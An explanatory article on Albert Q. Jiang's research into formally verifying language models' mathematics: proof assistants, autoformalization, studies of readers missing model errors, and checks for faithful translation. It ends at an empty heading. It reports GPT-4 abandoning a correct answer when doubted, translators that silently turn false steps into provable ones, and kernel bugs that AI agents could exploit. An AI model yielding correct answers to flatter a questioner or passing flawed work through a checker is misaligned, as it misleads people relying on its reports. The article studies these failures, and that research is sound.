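# Albert Q. Jiang on formal verification and trustworthy AI reasoning

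## Why does Jiang want a computer to check a model's mathematics?

Albert Qiaochu Jiang is a computer scientist who trains language models to write mathematics in a form that a computer can check. He is a founding member of the French company Mistral AI and its head of formal reasoning. His biography at ing.dk lists "planet-scale autoformalization" and safe superintelligence among his research aims. He took degrees in engineering at Cambridge and computer science at Oxford, then a doctorate at Cambridge in machine learning for theorem proving. He also worked part-time at Mistral during his doctorate. In September 2025 he announced a formal mathematics team in the job posting *AI for formal math researcher at Mistral AI*. The team is to build a single model that proves theorems, translates mathematics into formal language and works as an automatic proof agent.

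### What a proof assistant guarantees

Mathematicians mostly write proofs in prose, and other mathematicians judge them by reading. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one in which every step has been checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are so many steps that software is used to check them. A proof assistant is a program in which people write mathematics in a formal language and which checks every proof they write. Jiang's doctoral work relied heavily on a proof assistant called Isabelle. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians, according to Taylor (2026) in *Lean for the working mathematician*.

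Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. The informal proof, the one in ordinary prose, is a single sentence: one number is a + a, the other is b + b, so their sum is (a + b) + (a + b), which is again even. In Lean the claim and its proof look like this:

```lean
theorem even_sum (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) : Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
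  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first line formally states that for natural numbers m and n, if both are even, then m + n is even. The other lines prove it. They introduce a and b with m = a + a and n = b + b, then give a + b as the number whose double is m + n, and a small automatic procedure does the remaining arithmetic. Autoformalization means automatically producing such text from the English version, these days with a language model.

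Every proof in Lean has to pass the kernel, which *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes as a small trusted component around which the rest of the system is built. The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a professor or a chatbot wrote it. If the last line had used a + b + 1, the arithmetic would have been wrong and Lean would have rejected the proof.

The guarantee covers only the formal statement. If a model typed m + m where the claim needs m + n, the theorem would be that doubling an even number gives an even number, which is true and just as easy to prove. The kernel would accept the proof, but the original claim would remain unproved. Someone who can read both the formal statement and the ordinary-language claim has to judge whether the statement is faithful, meaning that it says the same thing as the claim.

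Such gaps occur at research level too. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code attached. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), counted around 38 of the 290 theorems with code where the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, and Lean's kernel had checked the code correctly.

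The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026 shows how careful checkers treat the statement and the proof separately. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) starts with the statement. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, already contained a short definition of the hypothesis that experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. People judged only that definition. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted the proof, which is 17 million lines long. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged the replay of all 175,187 modules through the kernel with no rejections.

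A kernel is software and can contain bugs. Breitner recounts a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, after AI models had become good at finding them. Developers responded in part by writing checkers that come with a proof of their own correctness, and two of these accepted the Riemann proof.

### The argument of the thesis

Jiang set out his position in his 2024 Cambridge thesis, *Language models for verifiable mathematical automation*, which aims to find out how language models can automate mathematical reasoning in a trustworthy way. He also expects stronger automation to scale to complex proofs and to let non-experts take part in mathematics.

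Formal proof without such automation takes a lot of work. In *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*, Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023) mention the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, which took a group of mathematicians and computer scientists eleven years to verify formally. They add that proof assistants are good at checking proofs but do little to help anyone find a hard one. People usually work out the informal proof first, then translate it into a formal one.

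Older software for automatic reasoning could not take over that translation because, in Jiang's account, it could draw only on libraries of formal mathematics and not on the far larger body of mathematics written in ordinary language. Other researchers had designed restricted forms of English with a formal grammar, but he judges these too rigid to be widely useful. Language models are trained on vast numbers of mathematical documents and accept a question in almost any wording, but nothing in the way they produce text ensures that the result is correct. Jiang proposes combining language models, for their flexibility, with formal tools, for their rigour.

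The thesis has four steps: evaluate language models, combine them with provers, translate, and verify. The evaluation shows that the models are good at recall and handling varied input, but weak at complex reasoning and algebraic manipulation.

Jiang uses language models for the parts of a proof that suit them. In the Thor system, a language model proposes the creative steps of an Isabelle proof and calls Sledgehammer, an automated prover, to find which known facts justify the details. A later system, Magnushammer, uses a neural network to select those facts and outperforms Sledgehammer, both on its own and as part of Thor.

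The next step is autoformalization, the translation of informal mathematics into formal language. Theorems that a model had translated this way were useful training data for proof search. Translating formal libraries into English produced MMA, a large set of matched pairs, and models trained on these pairs became markedly better at autoformalization. The last step, a method named Draft, Sketch, and Prove, turns an informal proof into a formal outline and uses automated provers to fill the gaps.

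This order follows the argument rather than the dates. The first autoformalization paper dates from 2022 and the evaluation ran in April 2023, so the evaluation cannot have led Jiang to formal checking. It later gave him a description of what goes wrong without it. Jiang did this work with others. In his list of the six papers behind the thesis, which Omohundro (2024) reposted in *Jiang's PhD thesis*, he credits collaborators with leading Magnushammer, though the argument that ties the papers together is his.

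### CheckMate: what readers miss

The evaluation used CheckMate, a platform on which a person talks with a language model about a problem and then rates each response. Katherine Collins and Jiang were the study's joint lead authors. The journal version, Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2024), appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* under the same title as the preprint. Volunteers, from undergraduates to professors, tried to prove undergraduate-level theorems with a model's help. The 54 problems came from ProofWiki, an online collection of proofs, with nine from each of six fields. The models were OpenAI's InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and participants did not know which one they were using.

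Before starting on a problem, participants rated from 0 to 6 how confident they were of solving it alone. They could then exchange up to 20 messages with the model, asking whatever they liked. Most began by asking for a definition, asking a general question, pasting in the whole problem or requesting a single step. Afterwards they rated every response for mathematical correctness and helpfulness, again from 0 to 6. The resulting public dataset, MathConverse, contains 261 rated interactions. Three experts separately questioned GPT-4 at length: the number theorist William Hart, Wenda Li, who works on formal mathematics and was one of Jiang's thesis advisors, and the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers.

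Participants liked GPT-4 best, though its ratings varied a good deal by subject. Its average correctness rating was 5.65 in linear algebra and 3.15 in number theory, based on a handful of problems in each. Across all models, ratings for correctness and helpfulness were strongly correlated (r = 0.83), but they sometimes differed. One response full of errors was still rated "somewhat helpful" because it outlined a correct proof and named the theorem the proof needed.

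Another finding matters more for Jiang's purposes. Some participants who had doubted that they could solve a problem alone later rated a wrong answer as completely correct. Hart examined examples of these answers and found plain errors, including a polynomial of degree n + 1 described as having degree n and a matrix wrongly described as equal to its own transpose. How often this happened is less clear. The University of Cambridge's press release, *New open-source platform allows users to evaluate performance of AI-powered chatbots*, states that less confident participants were "more likely" to accept wrong answers, but the paper reports only that there were instances of this.

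Comments that the researchers collected about a month later suggest how it happens. One participant admitted to often being too lazy to check a long response. The same person had asked for a sharper error estimate for continued fractions, received one, and noticed it was false only when rereading the whole exchange at the end. Another compared checking responses to grading homework, which is easy when everything is right or everything is wrong and hard when valid steps surround a mistake. In the press release, Jiang said the models write so well that "it's easy to be fooled by their responses".

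Hart's case studies show what kind of mistake was at issue. In one, he asked GPT-4 to prove that

3 = √(1 + 2√(1 + 3√(1 + ⋯))).

The way to approach the problem is to remove one root at a time. If the whole expression equals 3, squaring gives 9 = 1 + 2·4, so the next root inward must equal 4. Squaring again gives 16 = 1 + 3·5, so the one after that must equal 5, and the pattern n² = 1 + (n − 1)(n + 1) continues for ever. GPT-4 treated the expression under every root as the same. It went from 3 = √A to 3 = √(1 + 2√A), which is wrong because √A is 3, making the right-hand side √7. Hart then suggested removing the roots one at a time. GPT-4 readily adopted the idea but made algebraic and numerical errors at every attempt, until he abandoned the problem. He concluded that the obstacle was often "high school algebra rather than the depth of the mathematics".

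A second example of Hart's is more dangerous because the error is harder to notice. The task was to show that 1 + aⁿ = 2ᵐ has no solutions in integers when n and m are greater than 1. GPT-4 correctly observed that a must be odd, wrote it as 2k + 1, and expanded aⁿ into 1 + 2kn + 4s for some integer s. Then it restated the original equation as 1 + 2kn + 4s = 2ᵐ. The left-hand side is now only aⁿ, without the 1 that the original equation adds to it. Hart thought a human reader might well miss this. A proof assistant would reject that line, because the equation does not follow from the previous steps.

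Asking the model to check itself did not help. When Hart told GPT-4 to correct its work, it failed to find the missing 1, and each new attempt used a sound strategy but contained a different algebra mistake. When Li asked whether it was sure that (√2 − 2)² is greater than 0, GPT-4 apologised for its correct answer and replaced it with a wrong one.

Collins and Jiang argued that researchers should evaluate language models in use, with people, and not only on fixed lists of questions and answers. They asked developers for models that signal uncertainty, accept corrections and keep their answers short, and they asked users to pay attention. They did not present their findings as an argument for proof assistants. Their one remark on formal tools comes in a warning to mathematicians about heavy algebra, where they add that plug-ins or hybrids of neural and symbolic methods, which they had not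 explored, might help. The study supports the premise of Jiang's thesis, that reading is an unreliable check, but because no participant had a kernel to consult, it leaves open how much formal checking improves on reading.

In the study's press release, Jiang told users to verify the output themselves. One weakness of this advice is that the participants who accepted wrong answers doubted that they could solve the problem in the first place. If a kernel checked the proof, they would not have to follow every step. They would still have to understand the statement being proved, but that is usually a much smaller task.

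The evidence is also thin, as its authors acknowledge. The sample had only 25 entries, possibly from fewer than 25 people, since the researchers stored no identities, and they recruited participants through their own contacts. Participants rated the answers they had received themselves, so the correctness scores reflect what they believed. The correlation of 0.83 may therefore partly reflect people's tendency to find an answer helpful when they think it is right. The authors recommended sending the conversations to outside judges as a next step.

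The three models have since been surpassed, so a case for formal checking can no longer depend on GPT-4's trouble with school algebra. In September 2026 an Anthropic model produced a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, as Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, call AI "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally". Taylor gives instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading model can use to have their own paper verified.

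The case for computer checking can still rest on how hard it is for readers to find mistakes. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that, of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release, three that came without Lean code have since been retracted over a sign error. That mistake is about as small as the missing 1 in Hart's example, but it appeared in research papers, and the retractions count only the mistakes that somebody noticed.

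## What does a checked proof show about the model's answer and its reasoning?

A kernel catches the kind of algebra slip that readers in the CheckMate study missed, but it certifies less than most people want from a model. When a model responds to a mathematical question with an answer, an explanation and a checked formal proof, the check shows only that the formal statement is true. That statement may not match the question, and the explanation may still be unsound, because the formal proof can reach the same conclusion by another route.

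### Translating the question

Faithfulness depends first on the translator. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested whether general language models could translate competition problems into Isabelle after seeing a few examples. They expected little, since the web contains few texts in Isabelle and even fewer that pair it with English. They checked 150 translations by Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, and found that 38 (25.3%) were perfect.

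In a separate case study, Codex translated an Olympiad problem that asks for a proof that no function f from the non-negative integers to themselves satisfies f(f(n)) = n + 1987 for every n. Its formal statement correctly assumed that such a function exists and asked for a proof of a contradiction. In another problem, it mistranslated "linear function" as "linear f", as though Isabelle already had a definition named "linear".

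Mismatches of this sort between informal concepts and Isabelle's definitions were the most common fault, affecting 46 of the 150 translations. Another 20 contained syntax or type errors, which do little harm because Isabelle rejects the text. The 26 with missing or inconsistent assumptions are more worrying, since a statement that lacks an assumption can be valid Isabelle but describe the wrong problem.

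Even so, the translations were good enough to train on. Wu and colleagues had a prover search for proofs of them and then trained it on the proofs it found, which raised its score on miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, from 29.6% to 35.2%. A valid proof of a mistranslated theorem is still useful for training a prover, but it doesn't help the person who asked the original question.

### Draft, Sketch, and Prove

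The next step was to translate proofs as well as statements. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) credits Jiang with the idea of using proof sketches and with running the experiments. One of the paper's examples is to show that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a.

The draft is an informal proof, written by a person or a model. Here it moves everything to one side, so that the goal becomes 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 1, and then completes the square:

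(a − 5/28)² = a² − (10/28)a + (5/28)².

A square is never negative, so the right-hand side is at least 0. Multiplying by 28 gives 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 25/28. Since 25/28 is less than 1, the goal follows.

Codex then turns the draft into a proof sketch, which states the intermediate claims in Isabelle and leaves out their justifications. In shortened form it looks like this:

```isabelle
have c1: "(a - 5/28)^2 = a^2 - (10/28)*a + (5/28)^2"   <gap>
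have c2: "0 ≤ a^2 - (10/28)*a + (5/28)^2" using c1     <gap>
have c5: "0 ≤ 28*a^2 - 10*a + 25/28" using c2          <gap>
show ?thesis using c5                                  <gap>
```

Finally, an automated prover tries to close each gap, first with eleven standard Isabelle tactics and then with Sledgehammer. If any gap stays open, the attempt fails; otherwise, Isabelle has a complete proof to check.

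Jiang and colleagues tried this on miniF2F, for which people had already written the formal statements. Codex therefore never had to translate a question, and the results don't show whether it could have done so faithfully. The human-written statements also contained numerous errors. The team released fixes but used the original versions in its own experiments so that its scores could be compared with earlier ones.

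The automated prover alone solved 20.9% of the 244 test problems. The full method solved 39.3% with drafts written by people and 38.9% with drafts by the largest version of Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematical text. When Codex wrote the sketch directly, without an informal draft, the method solved 34.0%, so the drafts helped.

Minerva's proofs were often flawed, even though they scored nearly as well as the human ones. The team checked by hand 50 Minerva proofs that had each led to a formal proof accepted by Isabelle. Only 29 were entirely correct. Another 16 contained a clearly identifiable wrong step, and 5 were nonsense that merely rephrased the conclusion.

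In 13 of the 21 bad cases, the prover had found the proof largely by itself. In the other 8, Codex had repaired the argument by either skipping the wrong step or correcting it. Jiang and colleagues took this as a sign that Codex had some understanding of the mathematics and could cope with a noisy draft. Such repairs help if the goal is to prove the theorem, and their method requires only that a draft be useful. But the checked proof would mislead anyone who wanted to know whether Minerva's own proof was right.

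They also looked for a way to pick out the correct drafts automatically. When they set aside every problem the prover could solve alone, 27 drafts remained, of which 21 were completely correct and 6 had small errors. This raised the share of correct drafts from 58% to 78% but discarded 8 correct ones. So a checked formal proof is some evidence that the informal proof behind it is correct, and stronger evidence when the prover needed that proof's help. It is hard to be more precise with a sample this small.

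### Voting among checked answers

People who type a question into a chatbot do not have a formal statement ready. *Don't Trust: Verify* (Zhou, Staats and colleagues, 2024) addresses this harder case. Jiang is not an author, but three of his co-authors on *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* are. The team builds on that method and thanks him for help with Isabelle.

The method first samples 64 solutions to a problem from a language model. One problem concerns a herd of camels, with two humps each, and dromedaries, with one. There are 180 heads and 304 humps, and the question is how many dromedaries there are. If a solution gives 56, a model writes the formal statement that c + d = 180 and 2c + d = 304 imply d = 56. It then turns the solution into a proof sketch, and Isabelle's automated provers try to fill the gaps. The solution counts as verified if any of ten such attempts succeeds. The method returns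 the most common answer among the verified solutions, or among all 64 if none is verified.

On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, plain majority voting over solutions from a mid-sized Minerva model got 67.2% right. Checking raised this to 71.4% when Minerva also did the translating, and to 79.4% when GPT-3.5 wrote the formal statements. Switching to GPT-3.5 for the statements thus raised the score more than adding the checking had. When no solution to a problem passed, the method used the plain vote, so these scores do not measure how many answers came with a proof.

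The scores are now out of date. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 GPT-4o was getting 95% of GSM8K right at the first attempt. The difficulties with faithfulness that Zhou and colleagues described are less dated.

A mistranslation can contain contradictory assumptions, such as x > 0 and x < 0. Anything follows from a contradiction, so every wrong answer to that problem would have a valid proof. The first filter replaces the conclusion with "False" and runs the prover again. If the prover succeeds, the assumptions must contradict each other, and the filter discards the statement. A second filter prompts the language model to judge whether the translation is faithful and compares the likelihoods of "yes" and "no". It sometimes rejects good translations and lets bad ones through. On three sets of competition problems, removing either filter lowered the score by 0.4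 to 2.6 percentage points.

Some mistranslations are very hard to see. The value of 1 − 2 + 3 is 2, but if the translator declares these to be natural numbers, which cannot be negative, Isabelle evaluates 1 − 2 as 0 and gets 3. Isabelle can then prove the wrong answer but not the right one, although the formula looks exactly like the one in the question. The first filter does not catch this error because the translation contains no contradiction.

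The method also works only where the proof assistant supports the relevant mathematics. Isabelle had limited support for school-level geometry and probability, so Zhou and colleagues left out competition problems on those topics.

The method mostly checked the model's answers rather than its reasoning. On the same three sets, skipping the solution steps and letting the prover work from the formal statement alone lowered the results by only 0.7 to 2.7 points. In the herd problem, for example, finding d is routine for an automated prover once the two equations are written down, so a guessed answer of 56 could pass as easily as a derived one.

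A check does reveal something about the written argument when the prover needs the argument's steps to verify the answer. In another problem, two numbers have least common multiple 3720 and greatest common divisor 8, and one of them is 120. A sampled solution multiplied 3720 by 8 to get the product of the two numbers, 29,760, and divided by 120 to find the other, 248. The prover verified 248 when it had these steps to follow, but failed when a solution gave only the final number.

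### Checking the steps themselves

A more direct way to test an explanation is to formalize each step separately, as Liu and colleagues do in Lean. For example, if a solution transforms one inequality into another, the first becomes the assumption of a small theorem and the second its conclusion. An automated prover proved 81% of the 30,809 step statements they generated.

An unproved step may still be correct, because the translation may be faulty or the prover may have stopped too early. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the results as noisy evidence. A small neural network turns the pattern of proved and unproved steps into a score, which they combine with a score from a separate model that judges the steps in ordinary language. Using the combined score to choose among five Llama 3.1 solutions to each problem solved 60.0% of a set of competition problems, compared with 50.5% for majority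 voting. However, the combined score is an estimate and does not provide the certainty of a proof.

Step checking has another weakness, already suggested by the eight repaired drafts in Jiang's experiment. It exposes a false step only if the translator turns that step into a false formal statement. For *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took 12,784 steps from correct solutions and used a language model to plant an error in each. Eight translation systems put both versions into Lean, and a prover tried to prove or refute the resulting statements. The four systems trained specifically for translation often turned a false step into a provable statement, which the researchers call "silent correction".

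One example starts from 3ˣ = 5, and the planted error changes 45 in the step to 51. Kimina, a specialized translator, correctly made x a real number in the original step but made it a natural number in the false one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption is impossible and the false claim follows from it.

Among the specialized systems, those that translated correct steps best were also the most likely to silently correct wrong ones. Cornish and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of training them to produce correct Lean proofs. General-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did this much less often. The test can only undercount unfaithful translations, because it misses any change of meaning that doesn't affect whether the step is true.

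Silent correction would also be a problem when a person writes the steps. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) present a system that translates undergraduates' proofs into Lean and returns feedback in ordinary language. They warn that if the system quietly repaired a flawed argument, students could not tell whether it had understood and checked their own reasoning. So when a student clicks on a step, the system shows in ordinary language what the step's Lean version means, letting the student judge the translation without reading Lean.

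A formal proof may also use an entirely different argument from the written one. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* that Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as interchangeable. Their example is Euclid's theorem that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. Euclid supposes that one side is longer, cuts it down to the length of the other and derives a contradiction. A Lean proof can instead reflect the triangle onto itself. Both proofs are valid, but checking the reflection proof would not show whether Euclid's argument works.

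Mao and colleagues set out five conditions for a formal proof to follow a text. They divide the text into pieces, which must together cover all of it and each make a single assertion. Each piece must be formalized faithfully, the assertions must keep their order, and every earlier result the text cites must be in place before the step that relies on it. Scripts can check coverage, order and citations, while human experts check the other two conditions. Applying these conditions to the first three books of Euclid's *Elements* revealed at least 52 gaps, including two wrong citations in the English translation.

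The conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The researchers think perfect faithfulness is impossible because a formal proof has to supply whatever the author left out. Still, this comes much closer to checking an argument than Draft, Sketch, and Prove did, though it requires people to take part in the process again.

### How well can faithfulness be checked?

Translations have improved since 2022, but some are still wrong. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) reports a pilot study in which 19% of a leading translator's statements in graduate-level analysis differed in meaning from the originals.

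They illustrate the problem with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A faithful formal statement says that the set is non-empty and that some x in it satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y. If the translator leaves out "non-empty", the statement is false, because an empty set contains no such x, and no proof will succeed. Swapping the order of "some x" and "every y" is worse. The statement then says that for every y there is some x with f(y) ≤ f(x), which is true of any function, since x can be y itself. A kernel would accept the one-line proof. The example also shows that a word-for-word translation can be unfaithful, because the English sentence leaves out the non-empty condition too, and mathematicians supply it without noticing.

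A kernel cannot compare Lean with English, so researchers mostly ask another language model to judge. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, measured how many wrong statements such a judge accepts and tried to improve on it by combining several checks. One model compares the Lean statement directly with the source. Another translates the Lean back into English without seeing the source, and a judge compares that translation with the source. Where possible, a program also tests the formula on numbers. A vacuity check replaces the conclusion with an arbitrary one and tests whether the proof still works, which would mean that the proof never depended on the conclusion.

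| Collection | Wrong statements among those accepted: GPT-5.5 alone | Wrong statements among those accepted: combined checks | Correct statements flagged: GPT-5.5 alone | Correct statements flagged: combined checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 15.7% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 45.1% |
| Graduate-level problems | 4.4% | 1.9% | 11.4% | 38.4% |
| Undergraduate problems | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.0% | 14.7% |

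The combined checks let fewer errors through on all three collections, but they also flagged many more correct statements, which people or other AI agents then have to review. More than half of the special-function statements were wrong before checking, some of them deliberately, so the error rates would be lower for a collection with fewer wrong statements.

Mechanical checks can catch errors that language-model judges miss. One statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integral, a special function, should have ordered them by absolute value. The Lean version ordered them by real part, which is impossible for these zeros, so its assumptions were contradictory. Every language-model judge in the comparison accepted it. Only the vacuity check, which is closely related to the filter Zhou and colleagues had used, caught the error.

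Judges are also better at detecting that a formal statement is unfaithful than at locating its defects. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) had experts match each phrase of 460 mathematical texts with its counterpart in Lean and mark every defect. The strongest model they tested, GPT-6 Astra, distinguished faithful from unfaithful statements with 93.1% accuracy, averaged over the two groups. It located every defect in only 34.3% of the defective statements, and in 4.5% of those with two or more defects. Someone who corrected everything the model flagged would often still have an unfaithful statement.

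When Feng and colleagues withheld the surrounding text that fixed a statement's meaning, Astra recognized only 28.2% of the cases that had become impossible to decide. In the rest, it usually made its own assumption and gave a firm verdict. With the context restored, it judged nearly all of the cases correctly, so users can help a good deal by supplying the definitions and conventions that a claim relies on.

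People miss such things too. Under a convention set earlier in the book, a theorem in one linear algebra textbook is meant to hold for both real and complex vector spaces. The formal version in ProofNet, a benchmark curated by experts, covered only the complex case, and it was the reference answer until other experts re-examined the benchmark and corrected it.

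## Does Jiang think formal proof is necessary?

Formal checking takes a lot of effort, and someone still has to judge whether the formal translation is faithful. That effort might be unnecessary if models could become reliable at mathematics in ordinary language. Jiang's position on whether formal proof is necessary has shifted. At his PhD examination he defended formal mathematics as a necessary path for AI. He then criticised his own answer in an essay, worked for a time on informal reasoning, and returned to formal proof in 2025.

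Formal proof could be necessary for building a model that excels at mathematics, or for trusting its output. Jiang's thesis is mainly about trust, but his essay is mainly about building the model.

### The 2023 notes and the 2024 essay

In December 2023, after the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Jiang wrote on his personal page, *Thoughts* (2025), that even the most advanced language models could not reliably check very simple steps of abstract reasoning. He wanted researchers to train a better verifier, a system that judges whether reasoning is correct, but he was undecided about whether it should be formal. He wrote that formal signals are guaranteed to mean something but are "very conservative and not flexible". He did not elaborate, but a proof assistant, for example, rejects a correct argument if a single justification is missing.

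He had also become less confident that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) could turn an existing language model into a good verifier. Such models learn by imitating text from the internet, and he did not expect that to teach them mathematical reasoning. He advised researchers to pick either approach and start working on it, since the field would have to try both.

He was firmer at his PhD examination. An examiner asked whether teaching formal mathematics to AI might be futile, given that human mathematics ends up "post-rigorous". The term comes from the mathematician Terence Tao, who divides mathematical education into three stages. Students first rely on intuition and examples, then learn to do everything rigorously, and finally return to intuition, which they can now turn into a rigorous argument when needed. Jiang asked his examiners which stage AI had reached,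 and they placed it between the first two. He replied that, in that case, "formal mathematics is the necessary path to post-rigorous artificial intelligence".

In an essay dated 10 December 2024, he found "a huge issue" with this reply's assumption that humans and AIs take the same path to mathematical intelligence. He compares the quality of the feedback each receives. A good teacher helps a student who is right to extract a general technique, shows a student who is wrong where the mistake lies, and gives hints to one who is stuck. Training a language model reduces all this to a single number. People are also better than models at finding the part of a solution that made it succeed or fail. They mostly do this in conversation and rarely write it down, which Jiang thinks may be why models are bad at it.

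A model can read far more mathematics than any person, and developers can run many copies at once. This scale makes it easy to get plenty of feedback, but Jiang doubts that it makes the feedback good or varied enough. Developers may therefore eventually have to build a formal system with "two-way bridges" to and from natural language. He expects this to be painful, but he prefers its large, constant cost to computing costs that keep growing.

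The effort required may not be constant. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given computer program will eventually stop. No program can do that, so if they are right, nobody could finish a bridge that translates every text faithfully. But their result is about mathematical prose in general, and ordinary papers may be much easier to translate.

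The main example Bastounis and colleagues give is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. OpenAI published the proof along with a Lean version. One lemma in the written paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function by the first m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker, and its proof uses a different infinite series. Bastounis and colleagues claim that the Lean code does not check the written proof, not that the written proof is wrong.

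Jiang favoured formal tools, but when he wrote the essay he was working on informal reasoning at Mistral, for practical reasons. He predicted that the leading developers would not "do things the formal way" until it seemed the easiest route. Their models needed to be good at mathematics anyway, and informal methods were still improving quickly with scale. Anyone working on formal mathematics without such models risked a new release making their research obsolete, as BERT, GPT-3 and o1 had done to earlier work on language and reasoning. Jiang would consider his mission accomplished if he could hasten the realisation that formal tools are crucial. If informal mathematics alone led to mathematical superintelligence, he would "very happily" accept that he had been wrong about the necessity of formality.

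### Is checking easier than proving?

In the essay, Jiang also doubts that the generator-verifier gap is large for AI, while agreeing that it exists for humans. The gap is a popular idea in AI for mathematics. It holds that checking a proof is easier than finding one, so a model can improve itself by generating many proofs, keeping those that pass a check and training on them.

One of his objections is that the theory behind the idea doesn't fit real mathematics. In some formal systems, the time to check a proof grows polynomially with its length, while the number of possible proofs to search through grows combinatorially. If real mathematics worked this way, people would hardly ever find proofs hundreds of pages long, yet they often do. Jiang concludes that there must be a special class of problems that humans solve very efficiently. His other objection is that models have far fewer examples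 of people checking proofs than of people writing them, so checking might be as hard for a model as proving, or harder.

The shortage of examples matters only for a verifier that has to be trained. A kernel applies fixed rules, so it needs no training data. The objection about long proofs also has little force against a kernel. Even if finding proofs is easier than the theory suggests, a filter is still useful as long as it is reliable and takes little compute. Jiang had used such a filter in 2022, when he and his colleagues trained a prover on proofs that Isabelle had accepted, and the prover's score rose.

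Kernels generally take little compute to run. Lean's creator reports that the Lean checker con-leche gets through the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds (de Moura (2026), *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Very large AI-written proofs need more computing power. When Kevin Buzzard, who runs the Xena blog, tried to compile Anthropic's 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Such a machine is expensive for one mathematician but cheap compared with hiring people to read 13 million lines.

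One of the kernel bugs found in 2026 let Lean accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers. De Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that developers posted a fix an hour after receiving the bug report. Breitner, who built con-leche, has not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked to. Such a bug is also easier to deal with than a trained judge's poor judgement, because developers can find and correct the faulty code, then recheck every old proof.

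Jiang's doubt is more convincing for the formal statement, which a person or a model still has to judge. In an extreme case that Buzzard describes, the company Axiom had its AI system formalize the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The definitions behind the statement take up around 5,600 lines, and as of November 2026 Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the classification's 26 exceptional cases. Here the proof is helping to verify the statement, the reverse of what a verifier is supposed to do. Buzzard considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right, since a badly wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and therefore unprovable.

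### Back to formal work

Nine months after the essay, and after a $2 billion funding round, Jiang announced Mistral's formal mathematics team. He promised recruits hundreds of graphics processors each and the company's reinforcement-learning system. The team has since worked on models for Lean, such as *Leanstral 1.5*. Jiang doesn't explain in the announcement, which is a recruitment notice, why he returned, so it shows only that he and Mistral thought formal work was worth a large investment.

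He has not given up on informal judges. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Arena*, with Jiang as last author, study a weakness of training with verifiable rewards, where a program marks each answer right or wrong. The model attempts a problem several times, and training strengthens the attempts that beat the group's average. An attempt's advantage is

A = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

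If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. The model then learns nothing from that group, even if some attempts were much better reasoned than others.

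When the program gives every attempt the same mark, the researchers have a language model compare the attempts in pairs and turn the results into a ranking. When the marks differ, they keep them, calling verifiable rewards the "gold standard" whenever they are informative. A small Mistral model trained this way averaged 53.9 on six benchmarks, compared with 46.3 for the same model trained on verifiable rewards alone. The average was 51.6 when the language model ranked every group of attempts.

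Training only on a kernel's verdict would run into the same problem, because that verdict is also a yes or a no, though the experiment did not involve a kernel. The results also suggest that Jiang's doubts about model judges in 2023 were too strong, at least for training. They don't show that the judge is reliable enough to certify a proof, since the benchmarks score final answers and working code.

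### The test of 2026

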